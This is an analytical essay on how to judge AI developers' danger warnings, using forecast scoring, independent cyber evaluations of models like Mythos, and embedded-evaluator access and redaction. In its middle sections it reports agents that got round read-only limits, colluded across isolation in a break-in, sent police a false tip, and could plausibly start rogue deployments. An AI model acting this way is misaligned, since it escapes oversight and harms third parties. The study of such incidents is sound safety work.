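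Philip Morris's motives don't settle whether the law was good. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups also fought for it. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues, in *Influence of the Flavored Cigarette Ban on Adolescent Tobacco Use* (2017), linked the law's ban on flavours other than menthol to a 17 percent fall in the probability that an adolescent smoked cigarettes. Young people who turned to menthol cigarettes and cigars offset part of the gain. Still, rejecting the bill because Philip Morris supported it would have meant giving up a fall in youth smoking.

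An AI rule can be worth having even if it enriches the company that proposed it. Suppose a law cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to half a percent, which avoids an expected $500 million in harm a year. Suppose it also closes 30 start-ups that were each worth $5 million a year to their customers and owners, and costs ten large companies $10 million a year each. Its total cost is $250 million a year, half its benefit. Exempting the start-ups would improve the law only if they pose little danger, which may not be true, because a small company can adapt a powerful model that someone else has released.

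Asking who already complies casts suspicion on too many rules, because almost any good safety rule will resemble what the most careful company already does. It is more useful to compare the rule a developer proposed with the nearest alternative that would do as much for safety while burdening the developer more. For the leaked draft, that alternative was a bill already before Congress, and Anthropic had offered lawmakers weaker terms than the bill's on evaluators and on stopping a release.

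## Have the developer's past warnings come true?

Developers have been making danger claims since at least 2019, so enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts. A strategic developer exaggerates its warnings, so they should come true less often than it implied. A sincere developer will sometimes be wrong too, but it has no reason to always err in the same direction. Testing this requires warnings that an outsider can judge right or wrong, and developers have made few of them.

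### What makes a warning checkable

An outsider can score a warning if the developer states an event, a date and a probability, and if someone else can judge whether the event happened. "AI could be dangerous" meets none of these conditions. A developer could instead give a 10 percent chance that criminals will use AI to cause more than $1 billion of damage by the end of 2027, and name an insurer to estimate the damage.

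A forecast can state an event, a date and a probability and still be hard to test. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. If that happened, nobody would be left to record it, so the forecast can only be tested against smaller events leading up to a catastrophe.

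The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. It is the average of the squared differences between each forecast's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Imagine that a developer issues ten warnings, each at 10 percent, and one comes true. The nine that fail add 0.1² = 0.01 each, and the one that comes true adds 0.9² = 0.81:

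(9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09

A sceptic who gave all ten a probability of 0 percent is exactly right nine times and completely wrong once:

(9 × 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.10

The developer judged the risk perfectly but scored only 0.01 better than a sceptic who denied it altogether. If each warning really has a 10 percent chance of coming true, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten will fail, and the sceptic will then win with a perfect 0 against the developer's 0.01. An accurate developer would need about a hundred such warnings to have a 94 percent chance of beating the sceptic.

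The average also hides how wrong the sceptic was about the one event that mattered. A forecast of 0 percent means that something can't happen, so one occurrence refutes it. Crude exaggeration shows up in the average faster. A developer that put every warning at 50 percent would score 0.25 whatever happened, far worse than the sceptic in this example.

### OpenAI and GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI gave no probability or date for these harms and promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. It also admitted it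 wasn't sure the decision was right. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, later co-founded Anthropic.

OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, while watching forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that people there had talked about misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding and wrote no code for it. The talk had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the talk to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning had apparently created some of the interest it was worried about.

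With the full release, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it couldn't see every threat. The precaution may have worked, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the apparent lack of misuse, because students at Brown University had already published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Anyone who wanted to misuse such a system could already get one.

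Later models did bring misuse. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. The misuse often differed from what it had feared most, and included advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of the model's answers because it expected people to generate long fake articles, but found that the limits made little difference. In April 2023 the programmer Simon Willison searched Twitter for the phrase "as an AI language model" and found hundreds of accounts clearly run by GPT models.

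OpenAI's 2019 warning was wrong about GPT-2 itself but came true for language models in general within about four years, although OpenAI had misjudged which kinds of misuse would be common. The warning's wording allows both readings, so people on both sides still cite the episode.

Observers disagreed at the time about how much publicity the gradual release deserved. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", MIT Technology Review reported. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. On Clark's account, the decision was partly a rehearsal, and later events cannot prove that part of it wrong.

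### Biological weapons, 2023

Amodei gave a clearer date when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply the hard steps in making a biological weapon, which textbooks leave out. The models of the time could supply some of them, but unreliably. Amodei (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that in two to three years there would be a "substantial risk" that AI systems could "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers put appropriate safeguards in place.

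The prediction was therefore due between July 2025 and July 2026. Amodei predicted an ability, not an attack, and his written version applied only if there were no safeguards. In the spoken passage quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he said that the ability would let many more people "carry out large-scale biological attacks", and he did not mention safeguards. Someone who scores the spoken version will judge him more harshly than someone who scores the written one.

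No such attack had happened by October 2026, when Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, was still calling for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Whether the ability has arrived is harder to say. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June 2026, the last full month of Amodei's window, the heads of the three companies asked Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, saying that AI was making biological weapons easier to create. But this request repeats the developers' warning and is not evidence that it came true.

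Anthropic was more concrete in September 2026, when it described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support a weapon. One scientist had spent weeks trying to adapt H5N1 bird flu to spread between people. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases whether a state weapons programme was involved. All the work concerned diseases that already threaten public health, and the researchers who hid their location may only have wanted a better tool than their country allowed. The cases show demand for the kind of help Amodei described, but they don't show that the help was good enough to matter.

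Because Amodei gave no number, his Brier score depends on what "substantial" meant. If it meant 20 percent, he scores 0.64 if the ability arrived on time and 0.04 if it didn't. If it meant 50 percent, he scores 0.25 either way. In September 2026, after the window had closed, he asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on AI biological weapons, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). A scorer should count a renewed warning as a new forecast with its own date, because otherwise the due date can keep moving.

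Amodei also told the senators that AI might produce extraordinary insights across science and engineering in the same two to three years. He was almost exactly right about mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize each, in September 2026, two months after the window closed.

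### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, though headlines said the company feared the model could help make biological weapons. Anthropic later explained that test results had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

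"We can't rule it out" describes the company's own uncertainty and gives no date, so it can't be scored as a forecast, and a year without attacks doesn't contradict it. Adding safeguards that prove unnecessary wouldn't be a failure either. A company that adds them whenever it sees a 10 percent chance of danger should expect nine out of ten such decisions to look needless afterwards.

Kaplan said Anthropic could lower its protections if further testing showed that the model was safe enough, and outsiders can check whether it does. A company that keeps adding safeguards and never clears a model may be facing real danger each time, or it may not be looking very hard for evidence that its models are safe. Outsiders could tell which is true if the company published in advance the test results that would clear a model.

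### Mythos against the defenders, 2026

Anthropic's warning in April 2026 was more specific. When it kept Claude Mythos off general sale, the company said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes and disputes this claim. The warning implied that attackers with such a model would find vulnerabilities faster than defenders could fix them, but Anthropic gave no date or probability for that.

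The ability soon appeared outside Anthropic. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by September, researchers at Google and Anthropic had described criminals and state-backed hackers using swarms of agents to automate attacks. Researchers at the security company Calif had used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking anything.

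The closest thing yet to a direct test came in October, when security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before websites installed the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

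The episode supports Anthropic's claim about ability, since AI found serious flaws in software that most of the web depends on. It also shows that rivals' models could do this within about six months, so withholding Mythos could only have delayed attackers briefly. Defenders found the flaws first this time, but that is weak evidence about the next time. If defenders find such a flaw first 80 percent of the time and ten turn up in a year, the chance that attackers find at least one first is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

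### Agents outside their makers' control

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei also warned that people might find it increasingly hard to control AI systems as they gained autonomy. He classed this as a long-term risk, separate from those he expected in two to three years.

*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes several incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In May 2026 agents targeted RubyGems, a public library of code, and researchers linked them to hundreds of malicious packages there. Others turned a nearly abandoned wiki for German programmers into a message board and left roughly 18,000 posts, although OpenAI had meant to give them read-only access to the internet. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined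 the attack. Those figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In one case a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and the police marked it as spam. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

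None of this was a catastrophe, and part of it has a less alarming explanation. OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack because it wanted to see how well the agents could hack. The agents did as they were told but hacked the wrong target. The wiki is harder to explain that way, since those agents had not been told to break into anything and got around their limits just to swap answers.

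Amodei's errors help in judging motive because they went in both directions. He put his name to the GPT-2 warning, which overstated the danger of that model, and in his Senate testimony he expected control to become a problem later than it did. If a sincere forecaster errs towards alarm half the time and a strategic one 80 percent of the time, one error in each direction gives a likelihood ratio of (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.6, in favor of sincerity. That raises a 50 percent belief in sincerity to 61 percent. Two errors are a very small sample, and a critic could choose others.

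### Ability without harm

| Warning | Due | Did the ability or behaviour appear? | Did the feared harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could mass-produce fake content (2019) | No date | Partly | Hardly at all from GPT-2, but yes from later models |
| AI could supply the missing steps for biological weapons (2023) | July 2025 to July 2026 | Disputed | No |
| AI systems could become hard to control (2023) | "Long-term" | Yes, by May 2026 | Break-ins, but no catastrophe |
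| Claude Opus 4 might help novices make weapons (2025) | No date | Unknown at release | No |
| Hacking by AI could outpace defenders (2026) | No date | Yes | Not on a large scale by late October 2026 |

The developers have been better at predicting what AI can do than what people or agents then do with it. An honest forecaster should expect roughly this pattern, because harm requires several things to go wrong together. If an ability arrives on time with probability 0.8, someone tries to use it for serious harm within a year with probability 0.3, and defences fail with probability 0.3, then harm follows 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 7 percent of the time. A developer could be right about abilities four times in five, yet harm, which is what the public hears about, would follow only about one warning in fourteen.

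Precautions make it harder to tell whether a warning was right, since they may prevent the event it predicted. An observer can get around this by looking at cases where nobody took the precaution. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that malicious users who ran into Claude's safeguards often switched to open-source models. The group seeking help with the chikungunya virus, one of Anthropic's five biology cases, also took its request to another company's model after Claude refused. If open models reach the level that Anthropic warned about and serious harm stays rare for a year or two, Anthropic's safeguards can't be the explanation, and its warning probably overstated the danger.

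The word "could" also makes a warning hard to check, but this problem is easier to fix. A developer can honestly say "could" whether it means 1 percent or 40 percent, so the observer should ask for a probability before the due date. If the developer won't give even a rough range, the warning can't count in its favour later.

### Keeping score of the warners and the sceptics

Published scorecards disagree sharply. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists twelve prominent predictions. Of the five that had come due by August, only the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code was among the misses. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and reaches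 nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that almost everyone expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a forecaster would have done well by assuming that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

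The ledger and Todd can both be right because their methods differ. The ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, and it selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Todd compares many people's forecasts of the same measurements, including his own, which were too low. By either method, the developers' forecasts erred more by predicting developments too early than by being wildly wrong.

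Neither scorecard measures harm, so neither can show whether danger warnings come true. Some lists would give a distorted answer even if they measured harm. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can never show that a developer was right. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) reviews past AI warnings, including loss of control, and concludes that none of them has come true. Jones published this on 8 October 2026, after OpenAI had admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the conclusion holds only if "loss of control" means a catastrophe, a definition Jones never gives. Jones also counts Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Mark Zuckerberg's hopes for virtual reality as failures, though neither was a warning.

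Sceptics' forecasts do no better under the same rules. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt's prediction came true in little over a year. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd had given such a solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, which scores (1 − 0.07)² = 0.86, close to the worst possible.

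Sceptics hedge about danger as much as developers do. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say" but also wrote that it might wreak havoc. Almost any outcome would fit those two statements. Newport judged more firmly that Mythos was solid incremental progress rather than a nightmarish leap, because Anthropic's previous model had already found more than 500 unknown flaws. His claim is about how much the model improved, which laboratory tests can settle better than later events can. The computer scientist Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away has yet to be resolved.

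### The forecast still open

On 12 September 2026, Amodei said he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027.

Reports of Amodei's forecast have already changed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, gave only the early end of the window, "as soon as six months from now". Ortutay gave the full window but left out that Amodei had called it a worry. Anyone who judges the forecast by the headline in March 2027 will be testing a bolder claim than the one he made.

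Security experts split over the forecast within days, partly because it makes two claims, one about taking over the internet and one about damage. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible, since it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to a limit that ordinary botnets don't face. A swarm of agents needs a model and computing power to run on, so it must either use a commercial service, which can cut it off, or pay for its own chips. The claim about damage is easier to believe. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, thought that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers.

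An observer could therefore score the two claims separately and set the criteria now. Independent testers could check the ability by seeing whether agents can spread through a sealed copy of a large network and survive attempts to remove them. An insurer's estimate of $200 billion in damage would meet the low end of what Amodei described, though only he can say what he meant by "the entire internet". Todd's rule of thumb multiplies company leaders' timelines by up to three, so the ability might arrive as late as September 2029. The observer should therefore also decide in advance how to score a forecast that comes true late.

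Even with clear terms, a window without a takeover would be only weak evidence against Amodei's warning. If his worry amounts to a 20 percent chance of a takeover and his critics would say 1 percent, a window without one is 0.99 / 0.80 = 1.24 times as likely on the critics' view. An observer evenly divided between the two views would then lower their confidence in Amodei's figure only to 45 percent, but would raise it to 95 percent after a takeover. The 20 and 1 percent figures are guesses, because Amodei has not published a probability. He has until the window opens in March to do so.

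## Do independent testers confirm the danger?

Nobody can fully judge Amodei's forecast about the internet before September 2027, but outsiders can already test a model's hacking ability by giving it a network to attack. Corroboration is confirmation of a danger claim by someone other than the developer who made it. Its value depends on how much the outsider can examine without relying on the developer.

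Outsiders who only read a developer's report rely on the developer the most. The non-profit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), which had also seen some private material from Anthropic, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. A reviewer working this way can find a gap in the argument but mostly has to trust the company's measurements.

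Outsiders learn more by running their own tests on a model, but the developer still decides which version they can use, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off.

Outsiders can test a model without permission if anyone can obtain it, but such testing is rare for models from the companies that issue the warnings. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer and three on its own. Those three all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Nobody could test Claude Mythos this way in April 2026 because Anthropic decided who got it. Since June, the public has been able to buy only Fable, the version with filters.

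Outsiders can also try to reproduce a result with other models. If they succeed, the danger is real but not unique to the developer's product.

### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body to which Anthropic gave early access, ran the fullest outside test of Mythos. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI's task was to find out whether Mythos was a real step up in hacking ability, not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had tested models for hacking ability since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones.

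AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time. It could use up to 50 million tokens per run, where a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.

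These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain many steps together. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos failed on "Cooling Tower", a range with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so AISI could not tell how well it would attack the equipment.

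In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, if the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18 percent of the time by chance. "Cooling Tower" is the better sign of progress, because no model had finished it before.

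AISI has also had to revise its estimate of how fast models' hacking abilities are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI didn't know whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

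AISI corroborated part of Anthropic's claim that AI could outdo all but the best human hackers. AISI's test ranges had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, but could not say whether it would get through good defences. The researchers told Mythos to attack, so their results don't show whether it would do so unprompted.

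### How many false alarms?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate for Mythos (how often it reports flaws that don't exist) and no comparison with existing security tools.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 possible flaws in a piece of software and a developer needs two hours to check each one. If 900 are real, the team wastes 200 hours on false alarms. If only 200 are real, it wastes 1,600, and an older tool that found fewer flaws might have been more useful. The false alarm rate matters less for judging danger, because attackers can run each attack against their own copy of the software and keep the ones that work, so false alarms use up only computing time.

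As evidence of accuracy, Anthropic reported that security contractors had checked 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity ratings 89 percent of the time. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called this impressive but incomplete. The 198 findings reveal little about Mythos's other findings, and other researchers had found that similar models caught nearly every real flaw but also reported plausible ones in code that was already fixed. Anthropic had a reason to publish few details in April, since almost all the flaws were still unfixed, but it could have published an error rate without helping attackers.

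Software makers soon supplied some of the missing evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, spent two months scanning its code with Mythos and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release. Its engineer Brian Grinstead reported "almost no false positives", according to *How Mozilla crushed false positives while finding 271 Firefox bugs* (2026), which gives much of the credit to the system Mozilla built around the model. His remark therefore doesn't show how often the model is wrong without that system.

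Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, was less impressed. On his blog daniel.haxx.se (2026), he described a report that Mythos had produced on curl's code. It contained about twenty well-explained bugs, with barely any false positives, and a vulnerability that he did not consider alarming. Earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, but that may be because they went first and found the easier bugs.

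Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* draws on more than 500 hours of testing to compare the model with conventional scanners, as Khlaaf had asked. Tenable, a partner in Anthropic's restricted release, concluded that the real power came from combining the model with purpose-built software, context and expert supervision. Tenable sells security software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Mozilla's experience is consistent with it.

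Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* gives the kind of numbers that Khlaaf wanted. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, tested the models on code with 144 flaws that people had confirmed. Mythos found 13.9 percent of them, or about 20, and 80 percent of its reports were correct, which means about 5 false alarms. An open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, did better on both measures at $4.29 a run. The comparison is rough because Semgrep scored Mythos with a different method from the other models and ran it inside an Anthropic product set to look for a wide range of flaws. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Mythos being far ahead of every other model at finding flaws.

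### The same flaws with cheaper models

Others tried to reproduce Anthropic's most striking finds, including a flaw that had sat for years in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Newport reported that the security researcher Stanislav Fort gave the relevant code to eight existing open-weight models and that all eight found the flaw.

It was easy to read too much into Fort's result. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the study by Fort's company, AISLE, did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws when told to search a large body of code. It adds that the researchers conceded that building a working attack might take a model like Mythos.

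Knowing where to look removes most of the difficulty of finding a flaw. Suppose a system has 10,000 files and one contains the flaw. A cheap model recognises the flaw 90 percent of the time but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of clean files. It does very well when given only the flawed file, but when given all 10,000 it raises about 500 false alarms that someone must check to find the real one. A model that raised a false alarm on only one clean file in 10,000 would be far more dangerous, yet both models would pass Fort's test.

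If ordinary models can recognise decades-old flaws, attackers already have that help, which is more reason to worry about AI and hacking in general. But reproduction weakens a developer's claim that its own model is too dangerous to sell, because that claim implies the model adds to the danger. AISI's ranges are better evidence that Mythos does so than the FreeBSD flaw is, because Mythos had to find its own way through the network, and no earlier model had reached the end.

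### Who gets to look inside

An outsider who tests a finished model can't see how the developer trained it or what it did inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees. It had a stake in the idea, since it became one of OpenAI's assessors seven weeks later, but the July incident bears out its argument.

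Anthropic went furthest, announcing employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

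In September, Altman had promised employee-like access too. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is checking whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is examining what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

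| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | One agreed task each |
| Access | About that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and staff |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | They publish, but Transluce can't report results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion |
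| Pay | None, though Anthropic supplies free tokens | None for METR or Transluce, though OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing |

The assessors have been open about the limits OpenAI sets on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, starting in early December, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay for six people, who may also explain publicly what limited their work.

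Conversations with employees are the most contested part. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantial discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx thinks such conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

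An evaluator can have a financial conflict of interest even if it accepts no payment from the developer. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture, and according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture makes part of its money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would hurt its own business by finding that AI was too dangerous to use. Goodfire has a different kind of tie to a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

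### What the terms keep out

METR's first large assessment at Anthropic tested Amodei's main reason for slowing down, that AI was speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, up to the end of October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

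This supports Amodei's claim, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. The agreement for this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it announced in October. METR's next report will therefore be a better test of whether the new categories are as narrow as they sound.

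Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British office, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR’s work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December. A committee that read it privately could not help a rival train a model, so fear of speeding up competitors would be a weaker explanation for a second refusal.

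Earlier access terms allowed more to be left out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Each company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information. METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement.

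Silent withdrawal can distort a whole series of reports. Suppose half of all assessments find serious trouble, and companies withdraw from half of those. For every 100 assessments, 25 troubling ones and 50 reassuring ones are published, so a third of the published reports describe serious trouble instead of half. A troubling report that is published under these conditions deserves more belief than its terms suggest, because the company could have stopped it. This reasoning doesn't apply to results that flatter the company, and a high score for hacking may either embarrass a developer or help advertise its model.

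### Two confirmations that count as one

Suppose a tester confirms a danger 80 percent of the time if it is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. A confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and raises a 50 percent belief in the danger to 80 percent. If a second tester with the same rates independently confirms it, the ratios multiply to 16, and the belief rises to 94 percent.

Now suppose that half the time the second tester repeats the first one's answer. If the danger is real, both confirm it with probability 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72. If it isn't, both confirm it with probability 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12. The ratio is 0.72 / 0.12 = 6, so the belief rises only to 86 percent, and the second tester adds far less than the first.

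Testers can be wrong together without copying one another if their apparently independent checks share a flaw, which is called a common-mode failure. If such a flaw would make every tester confirm a false danger one time in ten, unanimous confirmation is at most ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it is false, even with a hundred testers.

Test sets are one likely source of errors that independent testers share. If the answers to a popular set of hacking challenges have leaked into a model's training data, everyone who uses that set will overestimate the model's hacking ability. Testers who all receive the same version of a model from the developer, with the same advice on prompting it, will also share any mistake in either.

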